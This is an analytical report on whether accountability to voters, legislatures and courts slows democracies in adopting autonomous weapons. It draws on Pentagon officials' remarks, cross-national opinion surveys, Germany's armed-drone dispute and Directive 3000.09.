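# Does accountability to publics handicap democracies in adopting autonomous military systems?

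## What exactly is the claim, and what would show it to be true?

Militaries in many countries are building machines that can find and attack targets with little human help. Defence officials and analysts often argue that democracies will adopt these machines later than authoritarian states, because democratic governments answer to voters, legislatures, courts and a free press, and that the delay will leave them weaker. This report calls that argument the handicap claim. It matters for deciding how fast democracies should build these weapons and whether they should agree to limit them. Robert Work, who was US deputy secretary of defense in 2015 and 2016, raised an early form of the worry.

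### What Work said

On 14 December 2015 US Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work spoke at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, about the "third offset strategy", a plan to stay ahead of China and Russia through artificial intelligence and autonomy instead of matching them weapon for weapon. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) offered a "hypothesis" that authoritarian regimes will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they regard people as the weak link and do not trust them. As evidence, he said that Soviet planners had wanted their "reconnaissance strike complex", a network joining sensors to guided weapons, to run without people. He also quoted the chief of the Russian general staff, Valery Gerasimov, who foresaw a fully robotic unit that could conduct operations independently. For the United States,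 Work held that only humans should decide to use lethal force, except in defence against attacks too fast for a person to handle.

None of this says that accountability to publics handicaps democracies, and part of it suggests that democracies have an advantage. Work thought the American advantage was people who had grown up in a democracy, and he expected them to beat their counterparts from authoritarian states. He added that if rivals responded by giving their own soldiers more initiative, their armed forces would become more democratic, which might also help the United States in the long run.

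Work raised the worry about American limits three months later, at a Washington Post event on 30 March 2016. The AFP report *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016) quotes him as saying that the United States might face "a competitor that is more willing to delegate authority to machines" and would then "have to make decisions on how we best can compete". According to Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, he also thought authoritarian rulers might like weapons that act alone because they would keep the power to act among a handful of leaders. Scharre's *The Terminator Dilemma* quotes the question people now remember Work for: "If our competitors go to Terminators" and the machines decide faster, even if badly, how would the United States respond?

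Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's top weapons buyer, went further in August 2016. According to Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016), he told an Army audience about an Israeli tank that detected incoming fire, swung its gun towards the source and then waited for a human to pull the trigger. He said that automating the last step "would take nothing", that others would do it, and that the United States would suffer "a fundamental disadvantage" if it did not do the same. Army leaders answered that they would not compromise on protecting civilians, and a Pentagon spokesman said Kendall had not suggested changing policy.

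In these remarks neither man blamed voters. Kendall attributed American restraint to concern about killing innocent people. An article from NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University, attributed it to the same concern and to international humanitarian law. But an officer can hold fire out of conscience or respect for the law even when no voter is watching. The handicap claim adds public accountability as a cause, and that needs its own evidence. Work came closer to the handicap claim after he left office, when he attacked the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a public movement against autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense's *Campaign To Stop Killer Robots ‘Unethical’ & ‘Immoral’* (2019) quotes his charge that the campaigners would accept more dead soldiers and civilians for fear of a weapon that might one day exist. This shows that he was angry at public pressure,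 but not that the pressure slowed anything.

The American limits were also weaker than Work's language suggested. In a 2016 New York Times interview, excerpted in Robohub's *The Pentagon’s ‘Terminator Conundrum’* (2016), he said "there will always be a man in the loop" for life-and-death decisions. Yet the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons contains no such phrase and bans none of them, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. Proposals within the department to develop such weapons must pass a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption.

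### Which systems

This report follows the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 in defining an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The definition includes weapons that a human supervisor can override (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). States have not agreed on a definition in international forums (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the American one may change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that.

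Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast about the air and missile defence system on a US Navy warship. Sailors can switch on an automatic mode, in which the system detects incoming missiles and shoots them down by itself. Countries have had such defences since at least the 1980s, though they have seldom used the automatic modes in war. Since democracies already have some autonomous weapons, the handicap claim has to concern wider uses, above all attacks on people and vehicles.

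A decision-support system is software that analyses data or proposes targets and plans while a human decides. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz discusses one example, Project Maven, a US programme to automate the analysis of drone video. He also discusses the American MQ-9 Reaper, the standard example of a remotely piloted drone. A pilot elsewhere flies the Reaper and decides when it fires. Horowitz observes that an autonomous version would differ only in its software and would look the same from outside. This makes it hard to count autonomous weapons country by country.

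People routinely confuse these categories, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complains, and the confusion makes the handicap claim harder to assess. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) found that American military AI is still mostly narrow tools that help people process data, and that drones still require considerable work from their pilots. Most of the available evidence therefore concerns decision support and piloted drones, and a public might accept both but still object to a machine that chooses whom to kill.

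### What counts as accountability

Public accountability is the ability of voters, legislatures, courts and the press to learn what a government does, demand reasons and impose consequences. Many delays in democracies have nothing to do with accountability. The US military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself, and Horowitz treats the decision as a case of bureaucratic resistance. He also notes that the US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, has hesitated to invest in uncrewed aircraft. Steckler lists entrenched culture, slow political and bureaucratic processes and a run-down industrial base as obstacles, and only the political processes have an obvious link to voters. Some delays are deliberate. Work himself defended the Pentagon's cautious testing as the way to make sure that machines do what their users expect (Breaking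 Defense, 2017).

A rough way to test whether accountability causes a delay is to ask whether the delay would remain if no outsider could find out about the programme or punish anyone for it. Delays caused by rivalry between armed services or a shortage of parts would remain, but a delay caused by a minister shelving a weapon until after an election would not. Procurement law is harder to classify because legislatures often write it to control military spending. But rules against waste slow purchases of trucks as well as drones, so the delays they cause don't show that objections to autonomy hold back autonomous weapons.

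### Slower at which stage

Adoption covers development, purchase, fielding and effective use in military units, and a state can lead at one stage and trail at the next. Horowitz's example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but was devoted to the battleship, and at first it wanted carriers mainly so that their aircraft could spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies saw that a carrier could serve as a moving airfield and strike on its own. The authoritarian Soviet Union later tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed, because coordinating the ship, its aircraft and the rest of a fleet is very hard. Regime type explains these outcomes poorly, since democratic Britain invented the carrier and then fell behind both the democratic United States and Japan.

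Scharre draws the same lesson for AI, that finding the best way to use a technology matters more than getting it first. Steckler thinks this would mean redesigning doctrine, units, training and supply for autonomous drones. So the claim that democracies are "slower" is incomplete on its own. Public objections might delay a purchase by two years without affecting how well soldiers later use the system. They might also force more tests, which could delay fielding but improve use.

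### Five premises and the evidence for each

Set out in full, the handicap claim has five parts:

1. Democratic publics object to these systems more than other publics do.
2. Their objections reach the people who decide.
3. The net effect is delay.
4. Authoritarian states suffer no equal or larger delay of their own.
5. Being later costs military power.

Surveys can test whether democratic publics object more, if researchers ask people under both kinds of government the same questions about the same weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, shows the kind of data needed. A gap that held up across several weapons and wordings would support the premise, and no gap, or a reversed one, would count against it. The answers may be hard to compare, though, because people under an authoritarian government may tell a pollster what seems safe. The premise is also stronger than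 the argument needs, since a democratic public must object enough to matter but need not object more than the public elsewhere. If Chinese and American citizens objected equally, but only the Americans could make their government listen, the United States might still adopt the weapons more slowly.

The claim that objections reach decision-makers has to be tested on particular decisions. Good evidence for it would be a vote, a court ruling or an official record showing that someone dropped or changed a programme because of public opposition. Programmes that went ahead against majority opinion, or that the public never heard about, would be evidence against it. Accountability is harder to detect when officials never propose a weapon because they expect an outcry. That would still be accountability, but it would leave no vote or cancelled contract, and only internal papers or candid interviews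 could reveal it.

The third premise is about the net effect of public pressure, which can speed adoption as well as slow it. Voters who dislike the idea of killing machines also dislike losing soldiers, and Horowitz argues that AI appeals to democracies because it can lighten the burden of war on the population and reduce the risk to troops. Data on the spread of armed drones bear on how strong that appeal is. Elected leaders can also push for speed. War on the Rocks reports that the June 2026 memorandum called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Testing the premise therefore requires evidence on both the programmes that protest held up and those that public pressure hastened. The premise holds only if the delays outweigh the accelerations.

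Work's hypothesis is about what authoritarian regimes want, so it doesn't settle whether they face delays of their own. Gerasimov's robotic unit was a forecast. The premise holds only if authoritarian militaries field comparable systems sooner and get them to work in ordinary units. Evidence against it would be programmes that stalled for reasons peculiar to closed political systems, such as subordinates who hide failures or rulers who fear their own officers. Delays on both sides have to be compared, because showing that democracies are slower than they could be does not show that they are slower than their rivals.

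Even a proven lag might be harmless. The last premise holds only if states that adopted earlier won battles, deterred enemies or gained bargaining power because they were earlier, and latecomers could not catch up in time. Cases where a second adopter copied the technology cheaply and used it better would count against the premise.

### Why comparing countries is hard

Comparing when democracies and autocracies adopt these systems doesn't isolate the effect of accountability, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Horowitz points out that rich countries with small populations or expensive labour, such as Australia, Canada and many European states, have a strong reason to replace soldiers with machines. Threat matters too: South Korea developed a semi-autonomous sentry weapon, the SGR-A1, to guard its border with North Korea. Alliances can delay adoption, because a protected state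 may feel no urgency, or speed it up, because the state may buy what its ally has already built. If a wealthy, threatened democracy adopts early, wealth or threat may explain the timing, and accountability to its public may have had no effect or even slowed adoption.

War experience may be the largest complication. CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager* asks why Ukrainian volunteers can field useful military AI software in weeks while many parts of the Pentagon struggle to do so with far more time and money. Both countries are democracies, so regime type alone cannot explain the difference. Steckler expects that a total war with an equal opponent would also lower most of the American barriers. But the comparison is imperfect because Ukraine postponed national elections under martial law, and the invasion changed both how its government answers to voters and its need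 for weapons.

Researchers can adjust statistically for wealth, threat and alliances. This works tolerably well for piloted drones, which many states have bought, but there are few cases of autonomous weapons, and China and Russia dominate the authoritarian side. The choice of cases can also mislead. CNAS's *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016) warned that a discussion confined to wealthy democracies may miss underlying trends. Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems. A researcher could compare a programme that drew protest with a similar one that nobody noticed, or compare the same ministry before and after a war began.

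Accountability itself would still bias the comparison, because auditors, reporters and legislators in democracies publish their militaries' failures. Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, could interview people inside the Pentagon and publish what he found, but few people in China or Russia could do the same. Delays are easier to find in democracies than in authoritarian states, so a count of known delays will make democracies look slower even if they are not.

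## Do democratic publics oppose autonomous weapons more than other publics do?

In early 2026 researchers asked people in China and eight democracies the same questions about military AI. Chinese respondents were more accepting of it than those in most of the democracies, which fits the premise that democratic publics are more opposed to autonomous weapons. But opinions differed much less between countries than within them, and people in democratic Taiwan were just as willing as people in China to accept a machine that kills on its own.

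### The nine-country survey

*Beyond Killer Robots*, by Andreas Jungherr, Antonia Schlude and Adrian Rauchfleisch, reports a survey of 1,000 adult internet users in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Ipsos conducted it between 28 January and 2 March 2026. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analyses in advance, which left them less room to pick favourable results afterwards.

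Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three do not involve killing: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three do: identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during a battle, and running a "defense system" that finds and destroys enemy units with no human involved. In each set, the first system analyses data, the second advises people in action, and the third acts alone.

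The table shows the average ratings for two of the lethal uses. The last column shows average agreement, also on a scale from 1 to 7, with the statement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | AI identifies air strike targets | AI defence system destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide over life and death alone |
|---|---|---|---|
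| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

In every country, the autonomous lethal system had the lowest average rating for appropriateness of the six uses. Its average was still slightly above 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, everywhere except Britain, where it was 3.89. *Beyond Killer Robots* mistakenly gives the midpoint as 3.5, which would put the British average above it too.

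Calling the weapon a "defense system" probably raised support for it, since the term suggests protection and most of the moral argument about killer robots concerns machines that go out and attack. The researchers expect that moral objections would have counted for more if the question had described an offensive weapon. The last column of the table also shows how much the answers depend on phrasing. Americans agreed strongly (6.05) that machines should never make life-and-death decisions alone, but gave a machine that does so a rating of 4.31.

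Nationality was a poor predictor of a person's support. Differences between countries accounted for about 5% of the variation in support across the six uses, and the rest was among people in the same country. The averages and spreads in the paper's supplement imply roughly the same share for the autonomous weapon alone.

Even a small share can leave a visible gap between two countries. On the autonomous weapon, the Chinese average was 0.67 points above the American one. That is about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers spread), so the two publics differ, but their answers overlap heavily. China was 1.09 points above the United Kingdom. Yet Spain came within 0.11 points of China, and the averages of the eight democracies ranged from 3.89 to 5.06, a wider spread than the gap between China and their overall average of about 4.45.

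These averages are approximate. People in different countries may use the same scale differently, and the researchers' checks suggest caution in comparing national averages. The averages also leave out people who said they could not assess any of the six uses, who made up 28.5% of respondents in France and 6.6% in China. These people tended to object more strongly to lethal autonomy on principle, so the French average probably overstates acceptance in France, and the real gap with China may be wider.

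### Enthusiasm for AI accounts for much of the gap

Jungherr and his co-authors wanted to know whether people judge military AI as a kind of AI, as a moral question about machines that kill, or as a form of military power. They measured people's attitudes toward each of these on a 7-point scale and estimated how support for military AI changed with each attitude, holding the others constant.

Support across the six uses rose most with the belief that AI benefits society, by 0.45 points for each extra point of belief. It rose by 0.17 points for each extra point of hawkishness, meaning readiness to accept military force. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference (−0.01, too small to distinguish from zero), so people who hold that view are apparently no less willing than others to let software read satellite images.

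Principled opposition mattered more when the researchers looked at the autonomous lethal system alone, in an extra analysis they had not preregistered. Each point of opposition went with 0.13 points less support. Belief in AI's benefits still had the largest effect, at 0.53 points, while the effect of hawkishness fell to 0.09. So the moral objection is real, but it applies to autonomous weapons and hardly extends to decision-support systems.

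The same figures help explain why China scored high. Chinese respondents rated AI's benefits at 5.24 on average, compared with 4.55 in the United States, 4.37 in the United Kingdom and 4.11 in Finland. If optimism about AI has the same effect in China as elsewhere, it would alone account for about 0.37 of the 0.67-point gap between Chinese and American scores on the autonomous weapon. The Chinese were also the most hawkish of the nine publics. Across the nine countries and six uses, controlling for individual attitudes removed 48% of the variation between countries.

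An authoritarian government may contribute to that optimism by shaping what people hear about technology. But people in Taiwan, which has a free press and competitive elections, rated AI's benefits nearly as high, at 5.00. The survey also measured attitudes only once, so it cannot show that optimism about AI causes support for weapons. Another attitude, such as general trust in technology or institutions, might produce both.

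### The 2018 poll, where China looked more opposed

An older poll seems to show the opposite. In late 2018, Ipsos surveyed 18,795 people in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded. According to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose...* (2019), 60% of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons, compared with 52% of American respondents.

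But support was higher in China too, at 32% compared with 24% in the United States. Support and opposition were both higher in China because far fewer Chinese respondents were unsure, about 8% compared with 24% of Americans. Among people who had an opinion, 65% of the Chinese and 68% of the Americans were opposed, a difference too small to be meaningful given the size of the samples. The 2018 poll therefore contradicts the 2026 survey much less than it seems to from the headline figures.

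The survey also gives little evidence that regime type explains these attitudes. The three publics most in favour of autonomous weapons were those of India (50%), Israel (41%) and Brazil (36%), all democracies, and China came fourth. In Russia only 18% were in favour, a smaller share than in the United States. Chinese opponents were about as likely as American opponents to object on moral grounds, with 67% and 70% respectively saying that machines should not be allowed to kill.

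Ipsos repeated the question two years later in 28 countries and found almost no change. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) reports average opposition of 61%. India was again the only country where a majority (56%) was in favour.

Differences in the survey questions probably explain part of why most people opposed these weapons in 2018 and 2020, while the average respondent in 2026 was mildly accepting. Ipsos first told people that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of lethal autonomous weapons, which implied there was something to worry about, and then asked how they felt about using them in war. The 2026 survey listed the autonomous weapon last among six uses, some of them harmless, and did not mention the UN or morality. Respondents judged whether it was appropriate, which is a weaker endorsement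 than support.

Wording of this kind should shift answers in every country in the same direction, so it explains the overall shift better than the change in China's position. It could still have affected Chinese respondents differently. The 2018 question was about weapons in general, whereas the 2026 survey opened with something "the military" does, so Chinese respondents who called such things inappropriate came closer to criticising their own army. Opinions may also have changed between the two surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and the drone war in Ukraine.

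The age patterns also suggest that the two questions measured different things. In the 2020 poll, opposition rose with age, from 54% of people under 35 to 69% of people aged 50 to 74. In the 2026 survey, older people were slightly more favourable than younger people, including towards the autonomous weapon. Young people may have become more negative about AI between the two surveys, but it is at least as likely that "killer robots" and a "defense system" make people imagine different things, and that older and younger people react to them differently.

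Researchers have argued about this problem for a decade. *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (2015) warned that some polls ask only about specific applications and so miss what people think about autonomy in general. In Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Michael Horowitz described an experiment in which support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose survey had found that about 55% of Americans were opposed, objected in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). She wrote that Horowitz had tested only scenarios that favour the weapons, such as one in which soldiers' lives were at stake, and that he should also have tested civilian deaths, malfunctioning robots and the fear that such weapons make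 war more likely.

Carpenter was right that the experiment could detect opinion moving in only one direction. But her objection supports Horowitz's broader point that opinion depends on the circumstances, because she expected this too. If it does, a single percentage for "opposition in democracies" means little unless we know which weapon people were asked about, whom it would be used against, and what it was compared with.

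### What changes people's minds

The weapon's error rate seems to matter a great deal. *Algorithmic Aversion?* surveyed 999 Americans, who each read one of five versions of a story about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents. In the story, a commander could send either a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous one. The versions differed in the risk that each drone would hit the wrong target and in whether military leaders were responsible for civilian deaths. Participants were then asked which drone they preferred.

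The Americans were at first clearly averse to the autonomous drone, but many switched to it once they read that it was even slightly less likely than the piloted one to misidentify a target. Naming someone responsible for mistakes did not raise support, and the researchers found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity lowered it. These results suggest that much of the opposition could fade if the machines improve. It might fade more slowly in practice, because the researchers simply supplied the error rates, while a real army would have to persuade people that its figures were true.

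People in different countries appear to reason about autonomous weapons in similar ways. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a survey experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk affected people similarly in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than the other three publics. This matches the nine-country survey's finding about China, but the summary does not give the size of the gap.

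Good performance may increase public support only up to a point. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, asked 1,046 Americans to judge military strikes that differed in weapon, effectiveness and expected civilian deaths. Civilian deaths mattered most, but people also disliked certain kinds of weapon regardless of the results. They often preferred a strike with a more acceptable weapon to a more effective strike with, for example, chemical weapons. The experiment did not include autonomous weapons, but if the public came to see them as it sees poison gas, a low error rate would not be enough to make them acceptable.

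Americans are also more likely to support developing AI for warfare when told that adversaries are doing so. In August 2018 Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked 2,000 American internet users whether AI technologies should be developed for warfare, and 30% agreed. Brookings then asked again, adding that adversaries were already developing them. Support rose to 45%, and opposition fell from 39% to 25%.

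Gallup found the same pattern in a spring 2025 survey of 3,128 American adults. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 39% supported American development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. If other countries developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% against. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) notes that strong support roughly doubled, to 25%. The interview itself may have caused part of the shift, since respondents who hear a second question with a threat added can guess that the threat is supposed to matter. But two organisations found shifts of about 15 points seven years apart, so at least part of the change is probably genuine.

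The nine-country survey offers weaker support for the idea that threats drive opinion. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were only slightly more favourable to military AI. Each additional point of distrust was associated with about 0.05 points more support. Distrust of China had no clear association with support anywhere, even in Taiwan. Surprisingly, people who saw more danger in AI were more supportive of its military use. Some of them may think it too risky for their country to leave a dangerous technology to others. *Beyond Killer Robots* also suggests that people who see large risks may simply regard AI as important.

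In the summer of 2025 CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, gave 1,202 Americans a briefing and the best arguments on both sides. Afterwards 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it, down from 81% a year earlier. This is consistent with Gallup's result, because a person can support building these weapons if other countries have them and also support a treaty that bans them for everyone.

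Many Americans also distinguish between developing these weapons and using them. In a February 2026 poll reported in a memo by ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, 49% favoured research on AI-controlled weapons without deployment, and only 21% favoured deployment. Three quarters thought AI was not yet reliable enough to make life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. This objection concerns the technology's current reliability, and the results of *Algorithmic Aversion?* suggest that it would weaken as the technology improved.

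Almost all of this evidence on rivals is American. Nobody seems to have asked the Chinese public whether American autonomous weapons would increase its support for Chinese ones. If the Chinese public reacts as Americans do, an arms race would raise support in both countries and might leave the gap between them about the same.

### Do Chinese respondents say what they think?

Ipsos recruits its panel in advance and knows members' basic details, so a cautious Chinese respondent may not feel anonymous. In the 2026 survey, Chinese respondents rated their trust in China to behave responsibly in the world at an average of 6.17 out of 7, while Americans gave their own country 4.64. The high Chinese rating looks like caution, or at least patriotism.

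It is less clear that caution inflated the answers about weapons. Chinese respondents put the autonomous lethal system last, as everyone else did, and on average they agreed (5.49) that machines should never decide over life and death without human control. Someone who wanted only to please the authorities would have had little reason to put that system last. It is also not obvious which answer is the safe one when the weapon is hypothetical and the question does not mention the Communist Party.

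Taiwan offers a check on whether fear of the authorities explains the high Chinese ratings, because its people share a written language and much of their culture with the mainland but can criticise their government freely. If fear were the explanation, Taiwan's ratings should have been clearly lower, and they were not. Answers in both places also clustered more tightly than in the West, and few people in either said that they could not assess the questions. These patterns may reflect regional habits in answering surveys rather than censorship. However, the threat of a Chinese invasion could give Taiwanese people their own reasons to want such weapons, so fear might still explain the mainland's ratings.

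A list experiment would be a better test. Respondents see several statements and report only how many they agree with, not which ones. Half of them see a list that also includes the sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share who agree with it. The nine-country survey asked its questions directly, so it provides no such estimate for China.

Experiments that vary the scenario avoid part of the problem. If every Chinese respondent adds a point to please the authorities, the added point is the same in each group and drops out when researchers compare the groups. The finding that Chinese people are more supportive overall is therefore less trustworthy than the finding that they respond to targeting risks much as Germans and Americans do. *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2017) used the same approach and found that the Chinese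 public is as reluctant as democratic publics to use force against a democracy. Chinese people evidently have some views of their own on war, even if no one can be sure exactly how supportive they are.

The Chinese samples may also be unrepresentative. Ipsos warned that its Chinese respondents in 2018 and 2020 were more urban, educated or affluent than the population. The 2026 survey used quotas for age, gender and region, but covered only internet users. If internet users like AI more than people who are offline, the survey overstates Chinese support, and the effect could be larger than in Finland because hundreds of millions of people in China are offline.

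### How the first premise fares

Democratic publics do not consistently oppose autonomous weapons more than other publics do. Indians, Israelis and Brazilians were more favourable to them than the Chinese in 2018, Russians were less favourable than Americans, and the Taiwanese were as favourable as the Chinese in 2026. In recent surveys, however, the Chinese appear somewhat more willing to accept autonomous weapons than Americans, Britons and Germans, and two separate studies suggest the same.

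Even the narrower version rests on one authoritarian country, China. The 2026 survey did not include Russia, and other comparative work leaves out authoritarian states. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2024), for example, surveyed France, India, Japan and the United States in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence*. The effect of China's government therefore can't be separated from that of the country's optimism about AI, its hawkishness or its habits in answering surveys, though Taiwan's case suggests that the government is not the main reason.

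## Have parliaments, courts and weapons rules slowed adoption?

Germany's parliament delayed the arming of the country's drones for several years, and there is a record of who refused and why. It is the clearest case of public accountability delaying a military system of this kind. In the United States, by contrast, Congress has mostly urged the Pentagon to adopt autonomous weapons faster, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon's internal review has stopped any weapon. In several democracies, the law prevents the legislators who oversee secret operations from learning about a particular operation in time to object.

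### How an objection could stop a weapon

Voters can remove a government, but they vote on many issues at once and know only what has become public. Their objections to a weapon have the most influence where parties govern in coalition, because a party whose members dislike the weapon can refuse to support the government unless it goes without it.

Legislatures have more influence through their control of money. A ministry must describe what it wants to buy before it gets funds, so legislators learn about the purchase and can block it. Germany's defence ministry must submit every contract above €25 million to the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. The US Congress also votes on military programmes each year, but details of secret ones go into classified annexes that few members read closely. Legislators can also question officials at hearings, sometimes behind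 closed doors, but they need a vote to cancel anything.

Courts can block a weapon only if someone has the right to sue and the law provides a standard to apply. In 2010 a US federal judge dismissed a father's suit to stop the government from killing his son, Anwar al-Awlaki, in Yemen. The judge held that the father had no standing and that the matter belonged to the elected branches. Yemeni relatives of people killed in a drone strike sued Germany over the American base at Ramstein, which relays drone signals, and lost in the Federal Constitutional Court in 2025. Both suits concerned the use of remotely piloted drones, and neither stopped it.

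Lawyers inside the ministry have a more direct say. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to check whether using a new weapon would break international law. If it would, the programme should end, but each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. According to *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), no state has publicly disclosed such a review of an AI-driven cyber tool.

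Reporters cannot block a programme, but they can inform the people who might. They rely on leaks, which often come late. For example, the public learned that the United States and Israel were behind the Stuxnet malware only after it had damaged Iranian centrifuges.

### Germany's armed drones

In 2010 the German armed forces began flying the Heron 1, an unarmed Israeli surveillance drone, over Afghanistan. Britain was already flying armed Reapers there, and many German officers wanted similar protection for their patrols. Thomas de Maizière, then defence minister, publicly backed armed drones in 2012. His opponents included much of the centre-left Social Democratic Party (SPD), the Greens, the Left party and some people in the churches. They pointed to American drone strikes in Pakistan and Yemen and feared that a weapon that put no pilot at risk would make force too easy to use. Some also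 expected remotely piloted drones to lead to autonomous ones.

The SPD joined Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats in government at the end of 2013. Their coalition agreement required the government to examine the legal and ethical questions carefully before buying combat drones. Ursula von der Leyen, the new defence minister, nevertheless asked in July 2014 for a drone that could carry weapons, and suggested that the Bundestag decide for each mission whether to arm it.

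The ministry chose the Heron TP, a larger Israeli drone, in January 2016. General Atomics, the American maker of the Reaper, sued over the choice, and a court in Düsseldorf did not finally reject its case until May 2017. In June, three months before a federal election, the SPD blocked the contract in the budget committee, arguing that the promised examination had not taken place.

After the election the same parties formed another government and agreed to lease the drones at once but decide later, after further debate, whether to arm them. The budget committee approved the lease, worth roughly €900 million, in June 2018. In 2020 the defence ministry held public discussions before recommending that the drones be armed, and the SPD's defence specialists were ready to agree. But in December Norbert Walter-Borjans, the party's co-leader, said that the debate had been too short and that only a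 thin line separated defending soldiers from killing by joystick. Fritz Felgentreu, the SPD's defence spokesman, resigned from that post in protest.

The SPD had already changed course on armed drones before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which people often credit with ending the dispute. The Greens had narrowly voted in June 2021 to accept armed drones under conditions. In November 2021, three months before the invasion, the SPD, the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats promised in their coalition agreement to allow them. On 27 February 2022, three days after the invasion began, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a €100 billion fund for the armed forces and said that Germany would go ahead with the armed Heron. The budget committee approved about €150 million for its missiles in April. The war did not produce the majority for armed drones, but it probably made that vote quicker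 and less controversial.

How many years Germany lost depends on the comparison. Britain had armed Reapers over Afghanistan by 2008, 14 years before Germany's 2022 vote. France decided to arm its Reapers in September 2017 and was flying them armed over the Sahel by December 2019, a little over two years before the vote. The Netherlands decided to arm its Reapers in 2022, the same year as Germany. After the vote, Germany waited until 2024 for its Heron TPs to make their first flight in German airspace.

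Public objection caused only part of this delay. A losing bidder brought the lawsuit, and certifying a large drone for European airspace is difficult regardless of public opinion. Certification problems had already led de Maizière to cancel the unarmed Euro Hawk drone in 2013, at a cost of more than €500 million. The SPD's refusal in 2017 added one year, and its refusal in 2020 added another sixteen months. Some of the delay between 2013 and 2016 was also due to the dispute, because the coalition agreement discouraged the ministry from pressing ahead. A fair estimate is that the dispute caused three to five years of the delay.

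Accountability caused this delay, since a German government that answered to nobody would have armed its drones sooner. But Germany was also slower than Britain and France, which have elected parliaments and a free press too, because its budget committee had to approve the contract and a party with doubts sat in the government. The handicap in this case came from that combination of vetoes, which many democracies do not have.

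The case also concerns a piloted drone, so it is limited evidence about autonomous weapons. Resistance to those might be stronger, since the 2021 coalition agreement that allowed armed drones rejected lethal weapons entirely outside human control. Parliament might also have less power over them. The Bundestag could vote on the Heron's missiles because they were a separate purchase, but a software change that lets an existing drone choose its own targets might never come before the committee.

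### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, a policy rather than a law, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. A person does not have to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment here covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and that the appropriate level varies with the situation.

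In practice, the directive constrains developers through its testing and approval requirements. They have to show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it stays within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must break off the attack or get further instructions from its operator. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, it must be tested again.

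Three senior officials must then approve the weapon before formal development starts: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it needs a second approval, from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman. An approved weapon must go through both stages again if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially.

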